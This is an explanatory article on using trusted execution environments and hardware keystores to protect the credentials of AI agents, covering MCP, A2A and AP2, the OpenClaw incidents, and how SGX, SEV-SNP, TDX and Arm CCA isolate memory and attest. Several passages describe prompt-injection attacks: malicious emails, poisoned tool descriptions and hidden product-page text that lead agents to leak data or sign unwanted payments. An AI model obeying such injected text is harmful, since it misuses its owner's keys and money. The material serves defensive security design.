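# Trusted execution environments for shared agent sandboxes and operating-system keystores

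## Why would AI agents need protected sandboxes and keystores?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer where the hardware prevents the rest of the machine's software from accessing the code and data inside. If a hospital runs a patient database in a TEE on a rented server, the cloud company's administrators cannot read the records, even though they control everything else on that server. A keystore is the operating-system service that keeps cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of programs. For example, a banking app on a phone can ask the keystore to approve a transfer, and the keystore returns the approval without giving the app the key.

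Both technologies are older than AI agents. Interest in using them with agents is recent, and it arose because agents now hold passwords, tokens and signing keys while spending much of their time reading text written by strangers. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed the field in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They judged several of the hardware parts mature enough for targeted use, but found no established framework for combining them for agents.

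### Agents, machines and keys

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools over several steps. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug might read a file, edit it, run the tests and record the change, each through a separate tool call. The model only produces text (the name of a tool and its arguments), and an ordinary program around it carries out the call and returns the result. That program runs with a user's permissions, so a tool call can read anything that user can read.

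The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those permissions. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether the account the program runs under may read it. On many servers, a hypervisor runs beneath the kernel and divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, which lets a cloud company rent the same server to several customers. A kernel can normally read the memory of every program it runs, and a hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine. A TEE prevents both from reading the memory it protects. The host is everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrator.

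A sandbox is a restricted execution environment, for example a container that shows a coding agent one project folder and no network. The case for sandboxing agents is strong. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands succeeded against agents without a sandbox. But a sandbox only protects the machine from the program inside. Protecting that program from the machine requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), so an agent that holds keys arguably needs both.

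A private key is a secret number paired with a public key. A program combines the private key with a message to make a signature, and anyone who has the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. Developers sign their Git commits (recorded changes to code) so that colleagues can spot forgeries. The check doesn't show whether the key's owner wanted the signature.

A signing key can be stolen or misused. A thief who copies the key can sign anything, anywhere, until the owner revokes it. In misuse, the key stays where it is but is used to sign something its owner never wanted. Protective hardware helps a great deal against theft but much less against misuse.

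### Which credentials do the protocols need?

Agents reach the outside world through agreed message formats such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools such as "read file" or "create calendar entry". The client, on the agent's side, fetches the list of tools and calls them with structured arguments.

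The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases its current access rules on OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user authorize a program to act on an account elsewhere without giving it the password. The client first sends a request with no credential, and the server rejects it and directs the client to an authorization server. Once the user approves access in a browser, the client receives an access token and attaches it to every later request. This is a bearer token, so anyone who presents it gets access. To limit misuse, the client must name the server it wants the token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for other servers.

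That design is sensible, but it covers only remote servers, and authorization is optional even for them. Under the specification, local servers, which run on the same machine as the client and communicate with it over standard input and output, should not use this flow. They should take credentials from the environment instead, which usually means environment variables, the named text values that a program inherits when it starts.

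Agent2Agent (A2A) instead covers how one agent hands work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes its four objects. An Agent Card is a public file that names an agent and lists its abilities, network address and the credentials it expects from callers. A task is a unit of work, a message carries content between the agents, and an artifact is the finished result. The agent handing over the work never sees the other agent's tools, memory or model. Google published A2A in April 2025, version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

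A2A needs more kinds of credential than MCP does. A client typically sends a bearer token with its requests. To get a callback when a long task finishes, the client also registers a web address and a secret for that task. An agent's operator can sign the Agent Card with a private key, because an attacker can otherwise copy a trusted card, change only the address, and receive work meant for the real agent. AG2, a framework for building agents, advises developers to keep this signing key out of the process that serves requests. Ghumare points out in the guide's second part that when agents delegate work, every agent in the chain can read a credential included in the messages passed along it, so credentials should go through a separate channel.

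Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who will not be present at the purchase first signs an "open mandate", a set of limits that contains the shopping agent's public key. The agent later finds a product and signs a "closed mandate" for that specific purchase with its private key. The merchant and the payment side check both signatures and confirm that the purchase fits the limits. The specification treats any role that a language model plays as a potential attacker, and requires deterministic code to do the checking. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, says a dispute over such a payment depends on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

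### Where the keys lie today

Most of these credentials are easy to reach. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), by Huawei researchers Sambrook and Sovio, describes the dominant pattern as keeping private keys in `.env` files (text files of settings), in the `~/.ssh` folder, or in a container's memory. Any tool the agent can call has the same read access as the agent. The kernel grants a read request if it comes from the right user account, whether the tool will sign a commit with the key or send the key to a stranger's server.

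Sambrook and Sovio sort current key-storage practice into three tiers. Plaintext storage is the worst, since a single file-reading call exposes the key. A software vault keeps the key behind an interface but loads the raw key into the server's memory when it is used, and a dump of the container can then recover it. In the most careful tier, the operator injects the key into an isolated container at run time and never writes it to disk, so only a privileged read of memory will find it. The raw key is in software-accessible memory at some point in all three tiers, and Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no software-only design can remove this exposure.

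That conclusion holds against an attacker who controls the kernel, but it is too strong for an agent tricked by an email, because such an agent ordinarily lacks privileged access to memory. A small signing program that runs under a separate user account and returns only signatures already keeps the key away from the agent's tools, so a hardware keystore adds less in that case.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

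Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which Forough and colleagues recount, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, and anything in that stream can steer what they do next, whereas ordinary software keeps its code separate from data such as emails. A malicious MCP server can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to decide whether to call the tool.

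A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Suppose an agent's owner asks it to sign a contract, but an email in the inbox contains an instruction to sign a different document as well. The agent passes that request to the keystore through a valid session, and the keystore signs without leaking the key. Both the agent and the keystore are confused deputies, since the email misleads the agent and the agent's request then misleads the keystore. According to Sambrook and Sovio, moving the key into hardware changes the attacker's task from reading the key to convincing the agent to use it. They measured how often such attempts succeed.

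### The OpenClaw incidents of early 2026

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an assistant agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their mail, chat and files. It launched in November 2025 and spread quickly. Writers often conflate several events from the three months after its launch, but the differences between them matter for keystore design.

The first was a plain software flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, the local process that manages its connections. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 2026.1.29 took the gateway's address from a web link, connected to it and sent the user's authentication token without asking. If a user followed a crafted link, the attacker received the token and could use it to control the gateway and run code. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw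 vulnerability notification* credits researchers at DepthFirst with discovering the flaw in late January. The developers released a fix shortly before the public disclosure on 3 February. The flaw's severity score was 8.8 out of 10.

In the second case, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks credential-stealing malware, found a live infection in which such malware had copied a victim's whole OpenClaw configuration. The malware searched the disk for promising file types and folder names and took the `.openclaw` folder, although it had no component aimed at OpenClaw. The stolen files included the agent's memory files, a file containing the gateway token, and `device.json`, which contained the device's private key in raw form. A thief could use that key to sign messages as the victim's device. Hudson Rock describes what a thief could do with the stolen files but reports no case of anyone doing it.

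The third was prompt injection by email. Sambrook and Sovio write that OpenClaw lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes, but the news story they cite, from The Hacker News (2026), is about Hudson Rock's malware case, in which malware read the files without manipulating the agent. Researchers have, however, demonstrated email injection against OpenClaw. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* describes how its researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked the assistant with an email designed to extract data. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) ran code on the victim's machine through OpenClaw's Gmail connection, without a click from the victim. At that time, OpenClaw's sandbox was opt-in, and the project's security policy put prompt injection out of scope.

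A keystore that never releases its keys would have stopped the malware from stealing the private key, because `device.json` would not have contained a usable key. It would have protected the gateway token less, because a bearer token has to leave the store to be used. An agent following instructions in a malicious email could also still have requested a signature from the keystore.

OpenClaw has since tightened its defaults. By autumn 2026, the project's *Security* page described a gateway that normally accepts only local connections and, on most chat channels, answers unknown senders with a pairing code. But the credentials are still largely stored on disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets. It lists MCP access tokens among the folder's contents and advises users to treat disk access as the trust boundary.

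### Three adversaries

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that hardening a single model is often insufficient, and that designers should define a realistic attacker before they build. For keys, the attacker's position in the system matters most.

TEEs are designed to resist a hostile host, an attacker who controls the machine the agent runs on. The attacker may be a cloud operator with access to the hypervisor, who can read an unprotected agent's memory in plaintext, or an intruder who has taken over a phone's kernel. The malware Hudson Rock reported was a weak attacker of this kind, since it only needed to be able to read the user's files.

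A hostile neighbour is an attacker already inside the sandbox, such as another agent, a compromised MCP server or a plug-in. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted 1,937 community-written add-ons for OpenClaw, more than 127 of which asked outright for private keys or passwords. Many of those may be careless rather than malicious, but the user cannot easily tell. OpenClaw does not claim to protect against a hostile neighbour; its guidance says that users who distrust one another need separate gateways and credentials, ideally on separate machines or user accounts. Putting the whole sandbox in a TEE does not help, because the attacker and the victim are both inside it.

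A misled agent is the most unusual of the three because nothing about it is malicious. It runs the code its owner installed, the hardware can attest to that code, and the agent is authorized to use the key it requests, but a web page it read has misled it. Isolation does not protect against such an agent, though a sandbox can limit what it reaches.

Real attacks combine these threats. For example, a hostile neighbour that cannot read a key may write a tool description that misleads an agent with access to the key.

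### A phone with two agents

In a hypothetical example, a phone hosts a coding agent and a shopping agent in one shared sandbox. Both reach their tools over MCP. The shopping agent also exchanges work with merchants' agents over A2A and pays over AP2. The phone's keystore holds three signing keys, and each agent requests signatures through a key handle, a reference that lets a program use a key without reading the key itself.

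| Key | Agent entitled to use it | Effect of a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Commit key | Coding agent, through an MCP tool | Marks a code change as the owner's |
| Card key | Shopping agent, for A2A | Vouches for the Agent Card, including the address to which others send work |
| Payment key | Shopping agent, for AP2 | Approves a purchase within limits the user has signed |

An attacker can misuse the payment key in three ways. If the key is stored in a file, malware on the phone can copy it. If the keystore recognises only the sandbox and not the individual agent, a poisoned tool used by the coding agent can obtain a payment signature. The third way requires no technical flaw. For example, the owner signs limits that allow running shoes for up to 120 euros, and hidden text on a product page steers the shopping agent to a worse pair at 119 euros from the attacker's own shop. Unless the limits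 also restrict the choice of shop, every signature verifies and the payment goes through.

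## How does a TEE isolate a computation from the machine around it?

A TEE protects memory with access control and encryption. Each time a program reads or writes memory, the processor checks who owns that address and blocks the access if the program has no right to it. To protect data outside the processor, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts what the TEE writes to main memory (DRAM) and decrypts it when the TEE reads it back, using a key that no software on the host can read.

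Most TEEs need both access control and memory encryption. Processors compute on plaintext, so a TEE's data sits unencrypted in the caches (small, fast memories for recently used data), where only access control protects it. But access control can't stop a thief who takes the memory modules out of a server and reads them in another machine. This "cold boot" attack is practical because DRAM keeps its contents for a while after the power goes off, especially when cold. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) describes such physical attacks as the main reason TEEs encrypt memory.

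Registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, need separate protection. Otherwise a hypervisor could interrupt a virtual machine while a signing key was in a register and read the key. When control switches from the TEE to the host, a trusted part of the platform saves the registers in the TEE's private memory and restores them when the TEE resumes.

### One read by a hostile hypervisor

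Suppose an agent with a signing key runs in a virtual machine on a rented server, and an administrator who controls the hypervisor wants the key. The virtual machine's page tables translate a program's addresses into "guest" addresses, and a second set of tables, normally managed by the hypervisor, translates those into physical addresses in DRAM. The administrator can therefore use the hypervisor to find the physical page that holds the key. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can then map that page into its own page tables and read the key in plaintext.

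When a hypervisor tries to read a key from a protected virtual machine's memory, the result differs across the three main designs for protecting whole virtual machines. On AMD SEV-SNP, the read succeeds but returns ciphertext. AMD's access checks block the hypervisor's writes to the virtual machine's memory but not its reads, so only encryption protects the key. On Intel TDX, the hardware keeps an ownership bit for every 64 bytes of memory. When the hypervisor reads a block that belongs to a protected virtual machine, the processor returns a fixed pattern and raises no error. On Arm CCA, the processor looks up the page's owner in a table the hypervisor cannot change. The access then faults before any data leaves the memory system, according to *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026).

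If the administrator removes the memory modules instead, they get only ciphertext from all three designs. But the difference between ciphertext and a fixed pattern matters for software attacks, because a hypervisor that can read ciphertext repeatedly can see when it changes. Wilke used such changes to recover encryption keys on SEV-SNP.

### Vendor-only designs: TrustZone and the Secure Enclave

Arm TrustZone, which dates from 2004, is the oldest of these designs and the one commonly used on phones. As *CCX* (2026) describes it, TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system and its trusted apps. The hardware prevents normal-world software from accessing secure-world memory, but TrustZone does not itself encrypt that memory.

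The secure world is a single compartment with a fixed partition, and the platform vendor typically owns it. Mordaunt considers it well suited to a few fixed services but not to many tenants who distrust one another. This seriously limits its use for agents, because a phone maker can put a key service in the secure world, but the developer of a shopping agent usually cannot put the agent there.

Apple's Secure Enclave uses a separate security processor on the same chip as the main processor. It is not an enclave in the sense of a protected part of a process. The security processor runs its own operating system in its own protected memory and communicates with the main processor through messages. An app can ask the Secure Enclave to create a signing key and then to sign data with it, but the app cannot load its own code there. In the earlier example of a phone with two agents, such a processor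 could hold the payment key but not run the shopping agent.

### Intel SGX: part of a process

Intel SGX, released in 2015, opened TEEs to outside developers. A developer splits a program into an ordinary part and an enclave. The ordinary part can enter the enclave only at fixed entry points, much as it would call a remote service. Enclave memory lies in a region that the host reserves early during boot. From then on, code outside the enclaves can't write to that region, and any attempt to read it returns a fixed value.

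The operating system still manages the page tables for enclaves, so SGX keeps its own record for each page. The record lists the enclave that owns the page, the address at which the page should appear and the permitted kinds of access. If the operating system's tables don't match the record, the access faults. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's registers in enclave memory before handing control to the operating system.

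SGX is better suited to small, self-contained code, such as a signing routine, than to a whole agent, because enclaves cannot run in kernel mode and so cannot contain a full operating system. Developers initially had to rewrite their software to use SGX. Library operating systems, which came later, supply enough of the usual system services to run many existing programs unchanged.

### AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX: a whole virtual machine

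Confidential virtual machines let the customer put an ordinary operating system and its programs inside the protected boundary with only small changes, instead of rewriting them. This suits agents, which tend to need a shell, a browser and many software libraries. But this design needs more than encryption, because the hypervisor normally controls the second set of page tables.

Suppose the agent's virtual machine keeps a list of approved sellers in guest page 5 and a list of blocked sellers in guest page 6. A hostile hypervisor cannot read either list, but it could redirect guest page 5 to the physical page that holds the blocked sellers. That data is still at its original physical address and encrypted with the virtual machine's key, so it decrypts correctly. The agent would then treat the blocked sellers as approved.

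SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records whether each physical page belongs to a virtual machine, the hypervisor or the firmware. For a virtual machine's page, the table also records which machine owns the page and at which guest address it should appear. In the example, the entry for the physical page with the blocked sellers contains guest address 6. When the agent accesses guest page 5 and the hypervisor's tables map it to that physical page, the addresses don't match and the processor aborts the access.

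The hypervisor can change the entry with a special instruction, but the processor then clears a "validated" bit. The next access raises an exception inside the virtual machine, whose kernel can refuse the page or accept it with a separate instruction. The hypervisor can therefore rearrange memory, but the virtual machine's kernel will detect the change. The processor also uses the table to enforce the ban on writing, by letting the hypervisor write only to pages marked as its own.

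Intel TDX instead takes control of the private page tables away from the hypervisor. Intel software called the TDX module manages a set of these tables for each virtual machine, and it runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot run in. The hypervisor can edit the tables only by calling the module, which ensures that no physical page is private to two virtual machines at once. If the hypervisor adds private pages while a virtual machine is running, the virtual machine receives notice.

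A confidential virtual machine also has to exchange data with the outside world, for example over the network. It does this through shared memory, for which TDX provides a second set of page tables that the hypervisor manages directly. One bit of the guest address determines which set applies, so the software inside the virtual machine controls what it exposes.

### Arm CCA and its Realm Management Monitor

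Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), announced in 2021, adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure ones. The realm world contains confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, and the root world contains the monitor, the most privileged firmware. The monitor controls a Granule Protection Table that assigns every page of physical memory to one of the four worlds, and the hardware checks this table on every access.

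The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) is a separate program that runs in the realm world and manages the realms. To start a realm, the hypervisor gives up some of its pages, and the root-world monitor reassigns them to the realm world, after which the hypervisor cannot read them. The RMM then enters the pages in the new realm's translation tables. *Sharing is caring* (2026) explains that when the host takes memory back, the RMM first ensures the memory has been overwritten with zeros.

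The Granule Protection Table separates worlds but not realms, which all share one world. The RMM uses translation tables to keep realms out of one another, so a bug in the RMM could expose every realm on the machine. Arm's reference version of the RMM is open source, so outsiders can look for such bugs. *Sharing is caring* contrasts the extensible RMM with AMD's closed-source security processor, which offers a fixed set of commands.

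A realm can read normal-world memory, which allows it to share buffers with the host, but neither the host nor TrustZone's secure world can read a realm's memory. The host also has no official way to check a realm for malware. According to *RealmEye* (2026), the interface between the host and the RMM lets the host create, run and destroy realms, but not inspect their memory or monitor their security.

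*CCX* notes that CCA does not natively isolate processes from one another, so agents that share a realm depend on the realm's own kernel to keep them apart. The hardware hides a hostile agent from the host as thoroughly as it hides the agent being attacked.

### Extending the boundary to GPUs

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. GPUs and network cards can also read a server's main memory without going through the processor's page tables. Arm's design therefore applies the granule check to devices as well. This prevents an untrusted GPU from accessing a realm's memory, but an agent that runs its model locally needs to give a trusted GPU access.

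A processor-only TEE can send work to a GPU but cannot protect the data once it is there. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential computing mode that, according to Forough and colleagues, extends the protected boundary into GPU memory through "Compute Protected Regions". This mode works alongside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

Newer systems attach the GPU more directly. Under CCA's device assignment, a GPU presents signed evidence of its identity and firmware. If the realm accepts the evidence, the RMM binds the GPU to that realm alone, and the GPU can then access the realm's memory at full speed. Encryption protects traffic between the processor and GPU from anyone tapping the link. NVIDIA advertises protection across an entire Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which combines 72 GPUs with 36 Arm-compatible processors. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential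 computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, a company representative calls this the first rack-scale TEE.

An agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't need a protected GPU on its own machine. But its prompts leave the TEE, and the model's operator can read them unless the model also runs in a TEE.

### What the host still controls

In all the server designs, the host still allocates memory and schedules the processor. Cloud companies need that control to reassign memory and processor time to other customers. Even without that control, the operator could switch the machine off, so no TEE can guarantee availability. In CCA, according to Mordaunt, the host controls whether a realm runs but cannot see what it computes.

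These designs protect a computation's secrecy but not its availability. In TDX, for example, a hostile hypervisor can write to a protected virtual machine's memory, but the hardware marks the overwritten block as poisoned. The next time the virtual machine accesses that block, the processor raises a fatal exception, which stops the virtual machine without revealing anything to the attacker.

If the host halts the shopping agent after it has sent a signed payment but before it has recorded the purchase, the agent might buy the item again when it restarts. Developers have to guard against this in the payment protocol, for example by giving each purchase a unique number that the merchant accepts only once. The host can also use its control of memory and interrupts to observe some of what a TEE does, and several known attacks exploit this.

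### Integrity, freshness and large memories

Encryption hides data, but it does not necessarily reveal tampering. Integrity protection detects altered data. Freshness protection also detects an old copy put back in its original place. Suppose an agent has a budget of 120 euros in memory and spends 100. If freshness protection is missing, an attacker who had saved the earlier ciphertext and could write it back would restore the full budget without knowing the key or the amount.

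The original version of SGX protected both integrity and freshness. Each time the processor wrote a block of memory, it encrypted the block with a number it never reused, built from a 56-bit counter and the block's address. It also computed an authentication code, a short check value that nobody can forge without the key. A Merkle tree covered all these numbers and codes, with each entry summarising several entries below it, up to a single root. The root stayed inside the processor package, so an old block restored to memory would no longer match it.

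This protection added work to each memory access because the processor had to check or update a path through the tree, and the path grew longer as the protected memory grew. The tree and the codes also took up roughly 25% of the protected memory. Intel limited that memory to 256 MB, which all the enclaves on a machine shared. In 2021, Intel released a redesigned SGX for servers that supports up to 512 GB per processor socket, about 2,000 times as much. At the old ratio, the tree and codes for that much memory would take up around 128 GB.

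To reach this size, Intel gave up the tree. The new SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all use a lighter form of encryption that works on 16-byte blocks. If P is the plaintext, T a value derived from the block's address and from random data chosen at boot, and E encryption with the secret key, then the ciphertext is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Nothing in the formula depends on when the write happened. The same plaintext at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext until the next restart, and an old ciphertext decrypts correctly if someone puts it back. According to Wilke, CCA also uses encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

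Access control has to stop the hypervisor from restoring an old copy of a TEE's memory, which would require writing to that memory. SEV-SNP blocks such writes outright, and AMD adds an integrity check for the registers saved when a virtual machine pauses. The new SGX keeps an ownership bit for every 64-byte block of memory, and the hardware clears the bit whenever code outside an enclave writes to the block. An enclave that then reads the block terminates.

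TDX has the strongest memory protection of the current server designs. In addition to its ownership bits, it offers an optional 28-bit authentication code for memory. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts, and a single failure permanently disables that memory location, which prevents repeated guessing. However, TDX checks only the integrity of memory and not its freshness, because the codes are stored in DRAM next to the data and an attacker with physical control of the memory could restore an old block together with its old code.

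The trade-off was reasonable for cloud customers who mainly fear malicious software, since 256 MB is far too little for a modern server application, but it left these designs weaker against attackers with physical access to the hardware. Wilke considers the lighter encryption sufficient on its own only when an attacker gets a single snapshot of memory, as in a cold boot attack. Wilke also showed that brief access to the memory modules let an attacker bypass SEV-SNP's write checks. Small security processors avoid this trade-off. Apple's Secure Enclave has little memory to cover, and recent versions still protect it against replay.

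### How the designs compare

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Every design in the table includes the chip in its TCB, so the TCB column lists only the other components.

| Design | What it protects | TCB beyond the chip | Memory limit | Open to outside developers? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | One secure world | Firmware, trusted operating system | Fixed partition | Rarely; the vendor decides | Phones, embedded devices |
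| Apple Secure Enclave | A separate processor | Apple's software for it | Small dedicated region | Apps can use keys but not load code | Phones, tablets, Macs |
| Intel SGX | Part of a process | SGX firmware, enclave code | 256 MB at first; now up to 512 GB per socket | Yes | Servers; early versions also on PCs |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Security processor's firmware, guest operating system | No set limit | Yes | Servers |
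| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | TDX module, guest operating system | No set limit | Yes | Servers |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (realm) | Monitor, RMM, guest operating system | No fixed pool | Yes, by design | Servers at first |
| NVIDIA H100 | GPU memory and computation | GPU firmware, the confidential virtual machine using it | The GPU's memory | Yes | Servers |

Intel dropped the original SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 12th Core generation, so a current PC may not offer enclaves. Confidential computing is more common on servers. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations used it in production and another 57% were testing it.

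Supporters of CCA often point to its small TCB. The AgenTEE paper, which describes a system that runs agents in realms, puts the RMM at about 27,000 lines of code, against about 300,000 for a hypervisor. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) gives a similar figure of 33,000. A program of that size is much easier to audit than a hypervisor, which is a real improvement for a customer worried about the cloud operator.

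However, the comparison leaves out most of the code that a realm's user has to trust. *More Granular, Less Trust* also counts about 500,000 lines for the monitor and at least 26 million for the operating system inside the realm, so the RMM is roughly 0.1% of the total. The operating system's size matters most for a shared sandbox, because a hostile agent inside the realm would attack that kernel rather than the RMM. Researchers have tried to remove the operating system from the trusted code. SHELTER, for example, uses CCA's granule checks to protect single applications, with only the monitor in its software TCB.

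### Can anyone buy CCA hardware yet?

In early 2026, Bertschi told the FOSDEM developer conference that no CCA hardware was publicly available (*OpenCCA*, 2026). Bertschi expected Microsoft's Cobalt 200, and probably NVIDIA's Vera, to arrive that year and Fujitsu's Monaka in 2027. Cobalt 200 and Vera have since reached customers, at least in rented machines.

*Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) introduced Microsoft's chip and confirmed that it implements CCA. Cobalt 200 virtual machines were generally available in 14 of Microsoft's cloud regions by 20 November 2026, according to *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026). *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported that Vera processors became generally available on Oracle's cloud in October.

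A customer who rents one of these machines can run a realm only if the provider's hypervisor supports CCA and the provider offers the feature. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Oracle does so yet. The standard Linux software was also late. *arm64* (Price, 2026), posted in July 2026, is the fifteenth version of the patches that let KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, run realms. According to a bug report for Ubuntu's NVIDIA kernel, Vera machines cannot run realms without an added series of patches.

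All three processors on Bertschi's list are for data centres. For now, the phone with two agents would have to rely on TrustZone or a separate security processor. Either could protect the phone's keys, but the agents would normally run outside the protected environment.

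## How does a TEE prove what it is running?

Suppose the owner of the phone in the earlier example rents a server and starts the shopping agent there in a confidential virtual machine. The agent needs the payment key. A dishonest host could start it in an ordinary virtual machine instead, claim that the machine was protected, and read the key when it arrived. With remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement of what the TEE has loaded, and the phone verifies that statement before sending the key.

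### Attestation step by step

Cocos AI is a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the platform's attestation procedure in detail. Other systems handle attestation in much the same way.

The process starts at launch. As the host loads the virtual machine's first code and settings, a trusted part of the platform hashes them. The resulting hash is the measurement, and changing a single byte of the loaded code would change it. Software that starts later needs its own record. Many machines keep one in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or a software equivalent. Each boot stage hashes the next stage before running it, and the TPM folds the new hash into a stored value called a PCR:

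PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each value depends on the one before, so later software can add to the record but cannot erase an earlier entry.

The phone then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before (64 bytes in Cocos AI). The virtual machine generates a new key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and passes the hash to the hardware. The hardware combines it with the measurement and the platform's version and signs the result. If M is the measurement, V the platform version, N the nonce, PK the TEE's new public key and K the hardware's private attestation key, the signature is

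σ = Sign_K(M ‖ V ‖ H(PK ‖ N))

where H is a hash function. To check the signature, the phone follows a chain of certificates. On AMD servers, AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key of that particular chip. The phone then recomputes H(PK ‖ N) and compares the other fields with a policy, a file listing the measurements and minimum firmware versions it accepts.

If everything matches, the phone encrypts the payment key with PK and sends it. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so the host cannot read the message. This is called attestation-gated key release. Martinez describes the same practice for cloud containers in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*. The *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues applies the idea to secret code, letting a developer check what kind of TEE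 a device has before sending it a confidential program.

Each field in the signature blocks a different attack.

| Missing field | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Run a modified agent that leaks the key, inside a genuine TEE |
| Platform version | Use old firmware with a known flaw |
| Nonce | Replay a report from an earlier run whose private key has since leaked |
| Public key | Forward a genuine report with the attacker's own public key, and receive the secret |

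Developers do get this wrong. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a critical advisory from August 2026 about Cocos AI, whose software could accept AMD evidence with an empty or missing field for the nonce and public key.

### Sealing and old state

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops. To keep data on the host's disk, it can use sealing, which encrypts the data so that only the same TEE, or the same code, can read it again. In SGX, for example, the processor can derive the sealing key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement. A modified enclave then gets a different key and cannot read the data, even if the change is a legitimate update. SGX also lets developers tie the key to their signing identity, which makes updates easier but extends access to other code from the same developer.

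Confidential virtual machines often use an encrypted disk instead of local sealing. Each time one starts, it attests to an outside server and then fetches the disk's key from that server.

Neither method provides freshness, so the earlier attack on the shopping agent's budget also works on a disk. It is easier there because the host can stop the agent and restore an older copy of the sealed file without touching the memory modules. The older copy decrypts correctly because the genuine agent made it.

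A monotonic counter, which software can increase but never decrease, can prevent this. The agent writes the counter's value into each sealed file and increases the counter with every update. When it restarts, it rejects a file whose number is too low. The counter has to be outside the host's control, since a hypervisor that emulates it can reset it along with the disk. Hardware counters tend to be slow, and those in flash memory wear out. A crash between writing the file and increasing the counter leaves the two mismatched, so the developer needs a recovery procedure that still rejects old files.

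The alternative is an outside witness. For a shopping agent, the obvious candidate is the payment provider, which can keep its own total of the agent's spending and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. The agent's stored total then matters much less, but the agent can't spend anything while the provider is unreachable.

### What a measurement cannot show

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is secure. If the shopping agent has a bug that sends its key to anyone who asks, the phone will still accept the buggy version if its hash is on the approved list.

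Language models make this worse. A measurement that includes the model's weights confirms which model is running, but nobody can tell from the hash how the model will react to hidden text on a product page. An agent also changes after launch as it reads messages and builds up memory. Sardar (2026) points out in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* that evidence covers a machine's state only at the moment of signing. Repeating the attestation helps only if something inside the TEE measures what has changed.

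The hardware also signs the hash of the nonce and public key without interpreting it. As Sardar and colleagues note, valid evidence therefore doesn't show that the TEE generated its key properly or is the only one that has it. They give the example of some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A key made from such numbers might be guessable, but the attestation report would still look normal. They don't report that anyone has broken an attested connection this way.

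An ordinary attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. In a diversion attack, an attacker who has obtained the attestation key of some machine anywhere in the world redirects the client's connection to that machine. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes this attack. It is a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found the problem in protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the usual server certificate, so that the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

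The simplest remedy is to check both. A policy can also list the identity numbers of acceptable chips, as Cocos AI's does, but participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a client should get the legitimate numbers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that machines prove which organisation they belong to, so that a client can accept only machines from an organisation whose premises it trusts.

### Where do the expected values come from?

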